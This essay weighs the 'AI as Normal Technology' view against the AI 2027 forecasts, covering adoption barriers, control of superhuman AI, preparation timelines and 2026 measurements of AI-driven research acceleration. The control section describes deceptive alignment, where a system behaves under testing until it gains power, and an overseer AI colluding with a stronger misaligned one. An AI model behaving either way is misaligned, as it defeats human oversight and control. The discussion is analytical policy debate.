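Narayanan expects economic transformation to take decades because the barriers arise in putting AI models to use, after they are built. In one sense he agrees with people who say that AGI is already here, because he thinks today's models would transform the economy over a couple of decades even without further progress, as people gradually removed those barriers. He cites electricity as a precedent. Factory owners who just replaced their steam engine with an electric generator found that it didn't work well. It took about 40 years to work out that electric power could be delivered wherever it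 was needed, and to reorganize factory layouts, training and hiring accordingly.

His list of barriers fits today's AI, but much of it would not apply to strong AGI as the two teams defined it:

- **Reliability.** The joint statement itself says that strong AGI would by definition match or exceed top humans here.
- **Existing systems.** It could use the same software and procedures as a new employee, so a firm would not have to rebuild itself first.
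- **Unwritten knowledge.** It would learn on the job at least as well as the best recruits do, which takes them months or a few years. A company might then copy what one system had learned to all the others.
- **Regulation.** This would remain, and so would the physical delays. A drug would still need its trial, and the law might still require a human signature.

The comparison with electricity is also weaker if AI exceeds human ability, because an electric motor can't learn how a factory works and adapt to it. Newman expects believers in fast timelines to argue that AI might adapt to the job, whereas earlier technologies required people to restructure the job around them. He adds that start-ups, lightly regulated countries and companies that ignore the rules, as Uber did with taxi laws, might out-compete everyone who waits.

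Even if a laboratory has built a system that exceeds human ability, Narayanan is right that it would not transform all work at once. But a delay of decades is much harder to defend, except where law or physics imposes it. That exception could cover a large part of the economy, including most of medicine, though it would cover much less of software, design or finance.

Narayanan would object to the assumption, because he doubts that a laboratory can produce humanlike AI any time soon. One of his reasons is the hypothesis that people improve their mental picture of a problem while they work on it, and so get better at solving it, while today's AI systems cannot. His team has been testing AI on research of this kind. They give AI agents a few thousand dollars and a problem that human researchers have solved without yet publishing the solution, and those researchers then judge the results. In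 the Substack note, he reported that the agents showed limits in creativity and judgement. But he allowed that developers might overcome these limits in the near future, and chose not to base his argument on them.

The two sides also disagree about what people should let such systems do. Narayanan says that a future in which AI owns and runs companies, and hires and fires people, is already dystopian because of what it does to human dignity and democratic government, whether or not the AI is aligned. He wants people to prevent that future through politics, and thinks that those who accept it as inevitable and hope for alignment are working against safety. In a footnote to the joint statement, the *AI 2027* side says that it may eventually make sense to hand important decisions to AI, once it has been rigorously shown to be aligned or adequately controlled, but that nobody is close to showing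 this.

Newman reduces the normal-technology view to a prediction and a choice. The prediction is that there is no fast path to AI so general and intelligent that it breaks the pattern of past technologies. The choice is that people will resist the temptation to take humans out of the loop. If strong AGI arrives soon, the prediction will have been wrong, and the view will depend on that choice alone.

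Keeping humans in charge would also be a harder choice than it is now. Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to be the main reason humans stay in charge, because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business. But strong AGI would make no more mistakes than the best employees, and under the joint definition it would work faster and more cheaply. A firm that kept humans in charge would mostly be paying extra for it. Narayanan and Kapoor would then have to rely on regulation for what they now expect from the market, and Narayanan does say that policy and politics will be necessary and hard.

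Alexander is more confident than Newman that AI at this level would bring large changes beyond jobs. He argues that even if nothing can surpass the best humans, people would face systems as able as Einstein, Mozart and Machiavelli combined, which would run many times faster and could be copied at will. Newman finds such arguments plausible but speculative. The world may already have enough Nobel-level scientists to find most of the ideas that are ready for discovery, so a million more might help less than one would think.

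### If AI is far beyond any human

Narayanan and Kapoor reject the concept of superintelligence and avoid the word in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, but they discuss AI that exceeds human ability. They accept that AI capabilities are likely to increase indefinitely, and they consider whether people can stop arbitrarily capable systems from gaining dangerous amounts of power. Their views on this level can therefore be compared with those in the takeover forecasts.

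Narayanan and Kapoor describe the path to disaster as having two steps. Rising capability gives AI systems more and more power, and that power leads to a loss of control. They say that people who worry about superintelligence are pessimistic about stopping the first step, and therefore concentrate on alignment so that powerful AI systems will not want to act against humans. Narayanan and Kapoor instead think people can keep capable systems from gaining that much power, and they have little faith in alignment as the main defence.

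Their methods of control come mostly from ordinary engineering. They suggest:

- auditing systems before deployment and monitoring them afterwards;
- giving each system access only to what its task requires;
- circuit breakers that stop a system when it crosses a safety threshold;
- making actions reversible;
- using simpler and more reliable AI systems to oversee more capable ones.

"AI as Normal Technology" argues against requiring a human to approve every AI decision, because the human either approves decisions without scrutiny or loses out to a competitor who doesn't require approval.

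Organisations also extend trust gradually. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a robot sent to buy paperclips as quickly as possible. If it breaks traffic laws or steals, its owners will shut it down and redesign it long before anybody gives it a more important job. Gradual trust works well against a system that is clumsy or takes its instructions too literally, but less well against one that understands the test and behaves until it has enough power, which researchers call deceptive alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an important engineering problem, and believe defenders have several advantages because they can examine the inside of the system, use AI to detect deception, and protect the infrastructure that a hostile system would have to attack.

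Alexander agrees that control is useful while AI is close to the human level. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, a mediocre control system helps give humanity the time to survive. He also grants that control might work indefinitely if AI stayed as limited as he thinks Narayanan and Kapoor imagine. But he expects control to fail against much more capable systems. He compares this to computer security, where a good password and some caution will stop an ordinary criminal but not a national intelligence agency determined to get your data. Intelligence agencies that face one another worry a great deal about whether their own agents are loyal, and Alexander considers alignment the equivalent of that loyalty.

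Comparing an AI system to an intelligence agency assumes part of what Narayanan and Kapoor deny. An intelligence agency is dangerous because it has money, staff, weapons and the backing of a state, as well as clever people. An AI system in a locked-down data centre would have only the cleverness, and the two sides disagree about whether it could use that to get the rest.

Alexander's point about using AI to guard AI is stronger. Narayanan and Kapoor expect better AI to help defenders as much as attackers. Alexander replies that there may be no defence if the defender's AI is also misaligned, because the two systems can strike a deal, as they do in the race ending of AI 2027. Overseeing the stronger system with a simpler, more trustworthy one avoids this problem, but the simpler one is likely to miss more as the gap in ability grows.

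Narayanan and Kapoor also write that control is much more tractable if AI will not be meaningfully more capable than humans who have AI to help them. This section assumes that AI does surpass them, and Narayanan and Kapoor have not argued that their methods would still work in that case. Their claim that control without alignment is "not particularly hard" is therefore about a world in which AI never gets this far ahead.

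Narayanan and Kapoor could still say that people need not give such a system power in the first place, but competition could push them to do so. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that companies in many industries, from steamboats to meatpacking, have raced to cut corners on safety, and that regulation ended those races. Among makers of self-driving cars, Waymo was careful and did better than its careless competitors. But their essay leaves out military AI, and Alexander believes that much of the competition with China would be military. An army that feared losing a war might give an AI system more power than any car company would.

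The two sides therefore still disagree on two points at the highest capability level. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI can outperform people who use AI, a doubt *AI 2027* does not share. If AI can outperform them, *AI 2027* expects every form of control except alignment to fail as its lead grows, while Narayanan and Kapoor's reasons for confidence mostly apply to a smaller lead. They have come closer to leaving open how dangerous AI this far ahead would be than to calling the danger low.

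### Why self-improvement matters to both sides

The guide concedes that the normal-technology thesis is more likely to be wrong if somebody achieves recursive self-improvement, and Narayanan gave this concession more prominence in the keynote. He called the framework correct and useful "unless and until" some discontinuity, for example through self-improvement, makes AI's future effects look very different from its past ones. He still does not expect such a discontinuity.

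Narayanan and Kapoor also write that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong, and the three levels suggest why. If automated research needs little feedback from the outside world, a laboratory could build AI that matches top humans, which they now doubt. Most of the barriers that slow today's AI would not slow that system, and further rounds of research might take it past the point where their case for control applies. If automated research instead needs years of outside feedback at every round, each of these steps is slower, and people have time to notice problems and respond. Alexander calls self-improvement the key point of disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor say it is not a crux for them, but their own arguments depend on it more than that suggests.

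## Whether the years beyond the horizon can be left aside

Narayanan and Kapoor end their forecast at a world in which AI is far more advanced than today's, and they decline to describe what follows. The *AI 2027* team thinks stopping there is a mistake. If the worst dangers come after that point, leaving them out of the forecast affects what people prepare for.

### The Industrial Revolution analogy

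Narayanan and Kapoor defend the stopping point with an analogy in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay. They argue that people living when the first Industrial Revolution began could usefully have imagined an industrial society and made plans for it, but that trying to predict electricity or computers would have been futile. They see their own position as similar, and expect that once the world they describe exists, people will be better able to anticipate and prepare for what comes next.

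The analogy combines the claim that nobody today can foresee the later stage with the claim that nobody needs to, because there will be time to prepare when it is closer. History supports the first claim fairly well. Narayanan and Kapoor base the second on their rejection of a fast takeoff, which they give as their reason for not looking further ahead. If AI did take off quickly, the world they describe might last only months, or about five years at the slow end of the range in *AI 2027*.

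Waiting is safe only if the danger becomes visible early enough to complete the preparations before it arrives. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord allows about five years for a book to be planned, published and become influential. Building a field can take longer. When Ord first met Allan Dafoe, who was trying to found the field of AI governance, Ord did not know what the term meant. Ten years later the field had hundreds of practitioners. Five years would be too little time to build a field like that from nothing.

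The "horizon bounding what we can meaningfully anticipate or prepare for" in Narayanan and Kapoor's guide is partly a conclusion of the normal-technology view, although it sounds like a limit on anyone's knowledge. Someone who expects a fast takeoff would put the horizon much nearer and would have no reason to be patient about what lies beyond it. Dismissing *AI 2027* for looking too far ahead would therefore be circular, because you have to reject its account of takeoff before you can put the horizon decades away. Narayanan and Kapoor do have separate grounds for rejecting that account, mainly external bottlenecks. Those arguments, if they succeed, justify waiting without the analogy, which can't replace them if they fail.

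A slow takeoff would also not settle whether the later years can be left aside. *AI is not normal technology*, a critique on LessWrong, argues that a transformation can be slow and still be unlike any before it. On this view, slow adoption is evidence about institutions, but only weak evidence about the technology or the world 50 years from now. That seems right, because a slow arrival gives people time but doesn't show that the technology will be harmless.

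Narayanan and Kapoor prefer measuring the present to predicting the future. They plan to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares AI agents on benchmarks, into an early warning system that identifies when agents become capable enough to transform a particular field. This could give people more notice, but a leaderboard can cover only systems its researchers can test, so it might miss one that a company kept to itself. Narayanan and Kapoor also say we may not know whether somebody has built AGI even after the fact, partly because the concept is so imprecise. Using a separate threshold for each field would avoid that vagueness. It is less clear whether these thresholds would give enough warning, which again depends on how fast AI moves from one to the next.

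### Scenarios for 2035 and 2045

When the *AI 2027* team asks about 2035, 2045 or whatever year the world will have been transformed by, Narayanan and Kapoor reply that such scenarios are meaningful only within the other side's worldview. They use "worldview" to mean a set of mutually reinforcing assumptions, vocabulary, ways of interpreting evidence and predictions. They have a point about the wording, because asking for the year of the transformation assumes that there is one. Someone who expects gradual change that depends on political choices can't name that year, much as a linguist can't name the year Latin became Italian.

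Many questions about 2045 don't depend on that assumption, however. For example, people with either worldview could answer whether AI will by then do most of the tasks that accountants did in 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor's 50-year prediction about jobs goes 30 years beyond 2045. They say they are concrete where they think they can be, so whether they decline to make a forecast depends more on the kind of question than on the date.

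Narayanan and Kapoor give a better reason for declining elsewhere in the guide. The social effects of a technology emerge from how people and the technology interact, so knowing everything about the technology would not be enough to predict them. Most observers did not expect AI companions to become so prevalent, while the widely predicted use of AI to manipulate elections had not materialised. They call the social effects of AI three to five years ahead "anyone's guess", even if AI gains no new abilities and its existing ones simply spread. If five years is too far to predict, nobody can give a detailed picture of 2045, whatever their worldview.

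So they claim to know how fast the effects will come, but not what those effects will be. These positions are consistent, since past technologies may have spread at similar speeds while changing society in very different ways. But they rely heavily on the prediction about speed, because it is also their reason for thinking it is safe to wait.

### Alexander's case for early action

In the AI Futures Project's reply, Scott Alexander argues on Narayanan and Kapoor's assumptions instead of his own. Even if the crisis is 50 to 100 years away, as he guesses from the gap between industrialisation and electrification, he thinks people should start preparing. He gives four examples of problems that people wish earlier generations had dealt with:

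- Climate change would be easier to limit if countries had started expanding nuclear power decades ago.
- The US federal debt had reached $36 trillion.
- Some bacteria resist almost all antibiotics because doctors prescribed the drugs too freely.
- Houses in major cities are unaffordable because builders did not put up enough of them.

Someone defending the analogy could reply that people can act early only on problems they can foresee, and that all four of these problems were foreseeable. The chemist Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much extra carbon dioxide would warm the Earth. Fleming, who discovered penicillin, warned in 1945 that careless use would breed resistant microbes. The growth of a debt can be calculated, and anyone could see that a growing city needs more homes. The examples show that people neglect problems they know about, but not that anyone can prepare for a problem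 nobody can yet describe, as a planner in 1780 would have had to do to write safety rules for power stations.

The examples also differ from AI takeover in how delay causes harm. Waiting makes debt and antibiotic resistance worse, because each year of borrowing adds to the debt and each needless prescription gives bacteria another chance to adapt. A year in which nobody works on preventing AI takeover doesn't obviously make it more likely, unless the preparations take so long that people run out of time. Nuclear power is the closest match among the four because, as Alexander says, it could take decades to rebuild.

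The broad outline of superhuman AI has long been familiar, and in that respect it is more like carbon dioxide in 1896 than electricity in 1780. The computer scientist Cal Newport complains that Silicon Valley futurists have been peddling recursive self-improvement since the 1960s (Newport (2026), in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*). Newport means this as a criticism, but it also shows how long people have been able to consider the idea. Narayanan even considers one specific part of it, the closed loop of self-improvement, worth regulating. But nobody knows what kind of system such a loop would produce, so technical safety work done today might not apply to it.

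Other preparations need no particular target. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risks, and this is already a form of early preparation. They want governments to act now so that society can cope better with developments nobody expects. Alexander supports many of their specific proposals, including transparency requirements, whistleblower protection and incident reporting, and describes the pair as perhaps 75% allies.

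The dispute is mainly over drastic measures. Narayanan told O'Reilly that AI safety doesn't require extraordinary steps such as pausing AI, and the Knight essay argues that drastic measures would do harm if AI turns out to be normal. Alexander concedes that the benefits of preparing shrink as the risk gets more distant, because distant risks are harder to foresee and prevent, but he thinks this discount is "less than infinitely large". His point is a good argument for modest precautions against a crisis in 2080, but a poor one for a pause in 2026, which would need either a nearer date or some reason to think that no milder measure would work later.

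Narayanan and Kapoor give another argument for learning more before taking drastic action. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and research could help establish whether it is. Their example is the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled the question. Alexander offers COVID-19 as a counterexample. In early March 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen described two camps, one that extrapolated the growth in cases and another that doubted the very bad scenarios without being able to explain exactly why. By the time the second camp could have been certain, it was too late to prevent a pandemic.

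Both examples are fair, but they differ in when the uncertainty ends. Astronomers had seven years to work with and could calculate an orbit from known laws. For AI, Ord thinks the uncertainty about dates is very unlikely to end before the events arrive. There are no known laws for calculating when a capable AI system will appear or how it will behave, so AI looks more like the pandemic in this respect. Still, COVID-19 was weeks away when people had to decide, and we can't infer from it how much to spend on a risk that may be 50 years away.

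### How long "long" timelines are now

So far the argument has assumed that the sceptics have decades to spare. Two weeks before Narayanan and Kapoor published their essay, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, pointed out in *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short* (2025) how much the usual meaning of "long" had changed. Before ChatGPT, she recalls, people with "short timelines" thought extremely advanced AI might come within 10 or 20 years, and wanted to start preparing at once because preparations could take that long. People with "long timelines" saw no evidence that it would come in the next 30 years, and wanted to concentrate on existing problems such as bias and surveillance. As recently as 2016, one writer took 8,500 words to justify giving advanced AI more than a 10% chance of arriving by 2036.

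Ord summarises Toner as arguing that, by 2025, many firm believers in long timelines expected human-level AI in 10 or 20 years. People used to give that same interval as the reason for starting immediately. In a subtitle in her newsletter, *Rising Tide*, Toner writes that the prospect of human-level AI in the 2030s "should be jarring".

This is a problem for readers who adopt Narayanan and Kapoor's case for waiting but expect human-level AI around 2040. Ord's example of somebody with long timelines is Erdil, whose dates are late only by recent standards. Erdil had a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work, and by November 2026 gave 2040 for full automation. The problem does not refute Narayanan and Kapoor themselves, who give no date and would have long timelines even in the old sense if Alexander's guess is right.

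One reader of Toner's post objected that timelines had become short only within tech circles. Two months earlier, someone had asked a room of computational physicists whether AI could soon replace them, and they laughed and said it would not happen in their lifetimes. The reader allowed that the physicists might not know the latest AI, but thought that people in tech might know just as little about physics. According to Williams, a mathematician working with an AI model has since proved the Riemann hypothesis. If that is correct, the physicists' prediction looks overconfident, although their job involves more than proofs.

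A single date also doesn't show how much of a forecast's probability lies in distant years. Ord reproduces one of Kokotajlo's forecasts, made before the revisions of November 2026, for AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Its median was 2030, but it put 24% on the years after January 2037. Ord's own median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% range from three years to a hundred. With a forecast that broad, "it could come within a few years" and "it will more likely take 10 to 20" can both be true, so people who seem to disagree may be stressing different parts of similar forecasts, and neither side can ignore the distant years.

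### Whether sceptics dispute the direction

If sceptics expect the same developments as *AI 2027* but later, the horizon only postpones the problem. The philosopher Dan Williams comes close to this conclusion in the November 2026 essay that splits the fast-progress view into three claims. Williams is broadly sympathetic to what the essay calls "responsible" scepticism, and names Narayanan as an example. Such sceptics accept that AI is improving rapidly and do not assume that human abilities depend on something a machine could never reproduce. Williams argues that the best sceptical arguments show, at most, that self-improvement will be slower, superintelligence more uneven and less powerful, and the transformation more gradual than believers expect, which would alter the speed and scale of change but not its direction.

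Narayanan and Kapoor would probably accept this about the transformation of society. They compare AI to electricity, and write that their view could be considered sceptical only in "the Silicon Valley bubble". A participant in *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* understood Narayanan to expect that chief executives could, before very long, hand most of their big decisions to AI. That account is second-hand, and Narayanan has called a future in which AI runs companies dystopian, but he evidently takes the prospect of very capable AI seriously.

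They would agree only in part on self-improvement. In his Substack note, Narayanan describes a series of steps from delegating tasks to AI, through automating tasks and then whole processes, to faster progress, recursive self-improvement and an intelligence explosion. He insists that no step is equivalent to the next. Someone who accepted that AI is heading in this direction would see them as stages of a single process. But by most measures, scientific progress has slowed while individual researchers have become more productive, and Narayanan thinks AI makes this worse because people who use similar models end up with similar ideas. If that effect were strong enough, handing more research to AI could slow progress. He suspects it is too early to tell whether the effect will hurt the AI companies.

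They would surely reject Williams's description of superintelligence, which they consider incoherent or impossible. Williams could call that a dispute about scale, since the claim that AI capability has a limit is in some sense about scale. But then almost any disagreement short of denying progress altogether would count as one about speed or scale, and classifying it that way would be nearly uninformative.

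Narayanan and Kapoor also deny that *AI as Normal Technology* and *AI 2027* lie on a single spectrum. Many people have looked for a position between them, but the pair warn that mixing the two risks an "internally inconsistent hodgepodge", because each has its own account of how technology affects society. The description of *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026), Narayanan's interview on The Ezra Klein Show, summarises their position as the claim that AI is similar enough to past revolutionary technologies for us to have a road map, which concerns where AI is going as well as how fast.

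Williams's account fits some other sceptics better. Interconnects, for example, accepts self-improvement and denies only the fast takeoff. Newport is somewhere in between, questioning the direction by writing that nobody knows how to build superintelligent machines or whether they are possible, but only the speed by adding that, if they are possible, many key innovations are still missing.

If superintelligence is impossible, we can safely ignore the danger of it in the years beyond the horizon, but if it is merely far off, that danger remains. Narayanan and Kapoor's "We do not know" does not establish that it is impossible. Williams, who shares much of their scepticism, knows of no sceptical argument strong enough to rule out the other side's view.

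### Whether a later arrival is safer

Kokotajlo and Narayanan agreed in their June 2025 debate that superhuman AI would be less dangerous if it came later, mainly because people would have more time to prepare. A small model shows what this depends on. Suppose the danger factor, the chance of takeover once superhuman AI exists, is 0.3 with no preparation and halves with every ten years of it. After *p* years of preparation it is

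0.3 × 2^(−*p*/10).

The numbers are invented, but they show how the arrival date interacts with the date at which people start.

| When preparation starts | Danger factor if AI arrives in 2046 | Danger factor if AI arrives in 2086 |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0.075 | 0.005 |
| Ten years before arrival | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Two years before arrival | 0.26 | 0.26 |

Forty extra years cut the danger to a sixteenth if people start working on it now, but only postpone the same risk if people wait until it is close. Taking comfort from long timelines is therefore somewhat at odds with using them as a reason to wait.

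Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that preparation need not be deliberate. They expect more and more human work to consist of controlling AI, and decades of that work would teach companies, courts and regulators a great deal even if nobody in them thought about takeover. In the model, *p* would then grow by itself. This is probably their best reply, but lessons from AI that people can outperform with the help of other AI may not apply to a system that outperforms everyone.

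Delay could also make things worse. Ord imagines transformative AI arriving in 2035 instead of 2028. By then US export controls might have pushed China into building a better chip industry, and China might have invaded Taiwan, cutting the West off from its biggest source of chips. People who had warned about AI for years might have lost their credibility because nothing had happened yet. Unemployment might be in double digits and public feeling about AI might be strong, which could make regulation easier. Some of these changes would help and others would hurt, and nobody has a way to estimate their combined effect. If transformative AI arrived within two years, though, Ord would bet on something like *AI 2027*, with a laboratory recklessly setting off self-improvement.

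A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of Ord's essay, *broad timelines*, also considers an early arrival riskier, and concludes that most people should concentrate on that case because their work would make more difference there. Ord agreed in an interview with Robert Wiblin that such work has the advantages of being more concrete and more neglected, but still favours a mixture of work on early and later arrival. One reason is that Ord gives transformative AI about a one in five chance of arriving within five years, so a project that takes five years to pay off keeps roughly 80% of the value it would have if there were no deadline. Another is that many of the slow projects on Ord's list, such as founding a research field or training students, could not be finished in time if people waited until the danger was apparent before starting them.

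## What measurements of AI progress and use show

AI improved very quickly during 2026, while most workplaces changed only a little. Supporters of *AI 2027* can cite the progress, and supporters of the normal-technology view can cite the workplaces. Neither fact is strong evidence for one view unless it was much less likely under the other. If a reader considers the two views equally likely, then learns of a result that had a probability of 0.9 under one view and 0.8 under the other, the odds between the views move only from 1:1 to 9:8. If the probabilities had been 0.9 and 0.1, the odds would be 9:1.

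The two author teams' forecasts differ most clearly once AI automates AI research, so measurements from inside AI companies could shift the odds most.

### The speed-up at Anthropic

The most direct evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free.

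METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace, at least on well-specified tasks. The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, that score has risen 1.9 times as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4.

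METR attributes roughly 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is more confident that growth in training compute is not the explanation. Outsiders can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR says much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations.

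Doubling the overall pace requires a much larger effect on the researchers themselves. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much larger. (Cotra now works at METR but took no part in the assessment.)

1. A model's overall capability depends on the product of training compute and the efficiency of the training methods. The growth rates of the two factors add up. If they start out equal and compute keeps growing as before, the methods have to improve three times as fast to double the total, since 1 + 3 is twice 1 + 1. Cotra's own range for this step is 2.5 to 3, which she widens to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.
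2. Better methods come from researchers' labour and from compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so that the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of their product. With the same compute, discovering methods two to three times as fast takes four to nine times the labour.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months of it, Cotra puts the necessary labour at perhaps ten times the old level.

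Informal estimates by Anthropic's staff are similar, at about 12 times. Cotra compares the effect to giving every researcher ten days for each day that passes in the outside world, which is more useful than hiring nine colleagues for each researcher.

Both sides can use this calculation. If it is right, AI has multiplied research labour by ten but progress only by two, because experiments and training runs did not speed up to match. This is a bottleneck, though it lies in the company's own data centres rather than in hospitals or courts. But the pace at which researchers discover better methods is also what Kokotajlo and colleagues track with their progress multiplier. They forecast a multiplier of 1.5 in early 2026 and 3 in January 2027, so a value between 2 and 3 in October 2026 is close to their schedule. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, puts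 Anthropic several months ahead of that schedule.

Other measurements of how much AI helps vary widely depending on whether they count activity or results. Anthropic reported that its engineers each produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026, but warned that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a May 2026 survey by METR (2026), the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI, but estimated that the value of their work had increased only 1.4 to 2 times. METR suspects that even the value estimates may be too high. Its own staff gave the lowest value estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew of earlier studies in which people overestimated how much AI had helped them.

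### A one-off step or a compounding one

LessWrong user nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, argues that METR may have measured a one-time increase in the speed of progress. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, arrived in September 2024. Epoch AI found that its index has since risen by 14 points a year at the frontier, against 6 for models without reasoning. Nostalgebraist attributes that change almost entirely to OpenAI. Anthropic's trend steepened only in late 2025, also by a factor of about two. If AI assistance had doubled the pace again after reasoning models did, the frontier should now be moving at four times its original pace. It isn't, so Anthropic may simply have made the same improvement a year later.

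METR's findings are consistent with this. It thinks factors other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, and its lower estimate for all developers together is what one would expect if Anthropic had been catching up. But METR also thinks AI is now the main reason the pace has stayed high, based on evidence that isn't public. The public evidence alone isn't enough to tell which reading is right.

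After a one-off step, the index would follow a steeper but straight line, whereas it should keep bending upwards if AI's help compounds. Cotra notes that a naive extrapolation of compounding leads to superintelligence within a year. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over that period.

Diminishing returns make it harder for AI to speed up AI research. Suppose each new idea took more work than the last, so that research labour had to double every year to sustain the old pace of progress. Sustaining twice that pace would require labour to quadruple every year. If hiring supplied one of those doublings, AI's contribution would have to double every year to supply the other, and grow even faster for progress to accelerate further. Nobody outside the AI companies knows whether AI's contribution is growing that fast.

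In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Cotra believes Anthropic has since passed another of its thresholds, for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", which it defines as twice the earlier pace. In the joint statement, both author teams had expected research to accelerate before strong AGI, "but not dramatically so". They gave no number, so they could reasonably disagree about whether doubling the pace counts as dramatic.

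### OpenAI's pretraining loss

A language model first learns to predict text, in a stage called pretraining. Its log-perplexity, or loss, is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gives to each piece of text that actually comes next, so better predictions mean a lower loss. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published the loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, measured on company code kept out of their training data.

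Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the pretraining losses of 13 models. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. If loss is measured in natural logarithms, perplexity fell by about 2% a year before the break and 14% a year after it.

This does not mean that AI is progressing seven times as fast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have nearly the same loss, although GPT-5.2 came almost three years later and is far more capable. OpenAI had made its progress in later stages of training, which this measurement leaves out. Since the loss barely changed while AI improved greatly, it may also exaggerate progress when it does change. Ord has raised the possibility that the shape of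 the curve is an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI acknowledges that the set of unseen code is small.

Even if the break is real, AI may not have caused it. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, proposes that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated human research at once. If so, the decline should slow when the backlog runs out, whereas it should continue or steepen if AI assistance is responsible.

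The broader capability indices do not show the same break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a possible explanation that METR researchers published on 5 December. They hypothesize that models differ in how much they gain from producing longer outputs, so a better pretrained model need not score proportionally higher once it can reason at length.

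Anthropic has since released its own loss curve. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but says it misses everything a model learns from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practise tasks such as writing code. So the loss data support the claim that OpenAI's base models improved rapidly in 2026, but they are much weaker evidence that self-improvement has begun.

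### Checkable work and judgement

In July 2026, Narayanan claimed that AI does much better at work a computer can check, and that it was nowhere close to making the surprising connections behind famous discoveries. He allowed for exceptions in narrow areas such as the Erdős problems, a large collection of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Navier–Stokes problem, which OpenAI's agents solved in September, is not narrow. This Millennium Prize problem asks whether the equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions. gw guesses that the model was GPT-6.2 Astra or one with the same pretraining, which would connect the result to the sharp fall in OpenAI's loss.

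The result counts against Narayanan's view of creativity, at least in mathematics, though it fits the claim about checkable work. It is also hard to infer creativity from a finished proof, since thousands of agents might find one by making a surprising connection or trying a huge number of ordinary ones. The research test that Narayanan's team is running should be more informative about judgement, because the graders have thought about the same problem as the agents for months.

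Choosing which experiments to run also takes judgement, and Cotra's calculation suggests how much it could matter. If an AI system chose experiments so well that researchers learned twice as much from the same compute, the effect would be the same as doubling the compute for experiments. Discovery would speed up by a factor of the square root of 2, or about 1.4, with no extra labour. The AI would ease a research bottleneck by making better decisions, without any new data from the outside world.

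AI research includes both work with checkable results and work that needs judgement. How much of it a company can automate may depend on how much progress comes from problems the company can turn into experiments with measurable results.

### Reliability

Narayanan's team at Princeton has measured a different limit on the use of AI. An agent's accuracy is the share of tasks it gets right on average, and most benchmarks report nothing else. The team used ten to twelve further metrics, which it grouped under four headings:

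- **Consistency:** whether the agent succeeds on the same tasks every time
- **Robustness:** whether it still succeeds when its surroundings change slightly
- **Calibration:** whether it can tell afterwards that it has failed
- **Operational safety:** whether people can undo the damage when it fails

Two agents can both score 70% on a benchmark but differ in how consistently they succeed, which affects how useful they are. One might always succeed at the same 70% of tasks, so a company could give it those tasks and have people do the rest. The other might fail at random, with a 30% chance of failure on each task. It would complete ten tasks in a row less than 3% of the time, and nobody would know in advance which ones to check.

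Narayanan told the machine learning conference in July that the team had tested models that three leading companies released over about 24 months. On two benchmarks, accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability rose by only five to ten percentage points. This supports the normal-technology view quite directly, because organisations name reliability as their main concern about AI, and it improves slowly even while capability improves fast.

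The measurement is weaker evidence about how long unreliability will last. In the joint statement, the *AI 2027* team expected developers to fix the most embarrassing kinds of unreliability plausibly within five years and probably within ten. Suppose an agent is 75% reliable and a company needs 99%. At the pace Narayanan reported, closing that gap would take about five to ten years, which matches the team's forecast. Starting from 60%, it would take eight to sixteen. The last few points may also be the hardest to gain, and models released since July may have broken the trend, so the measurement does not yet show which team is right.

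### Driverless cars and employment

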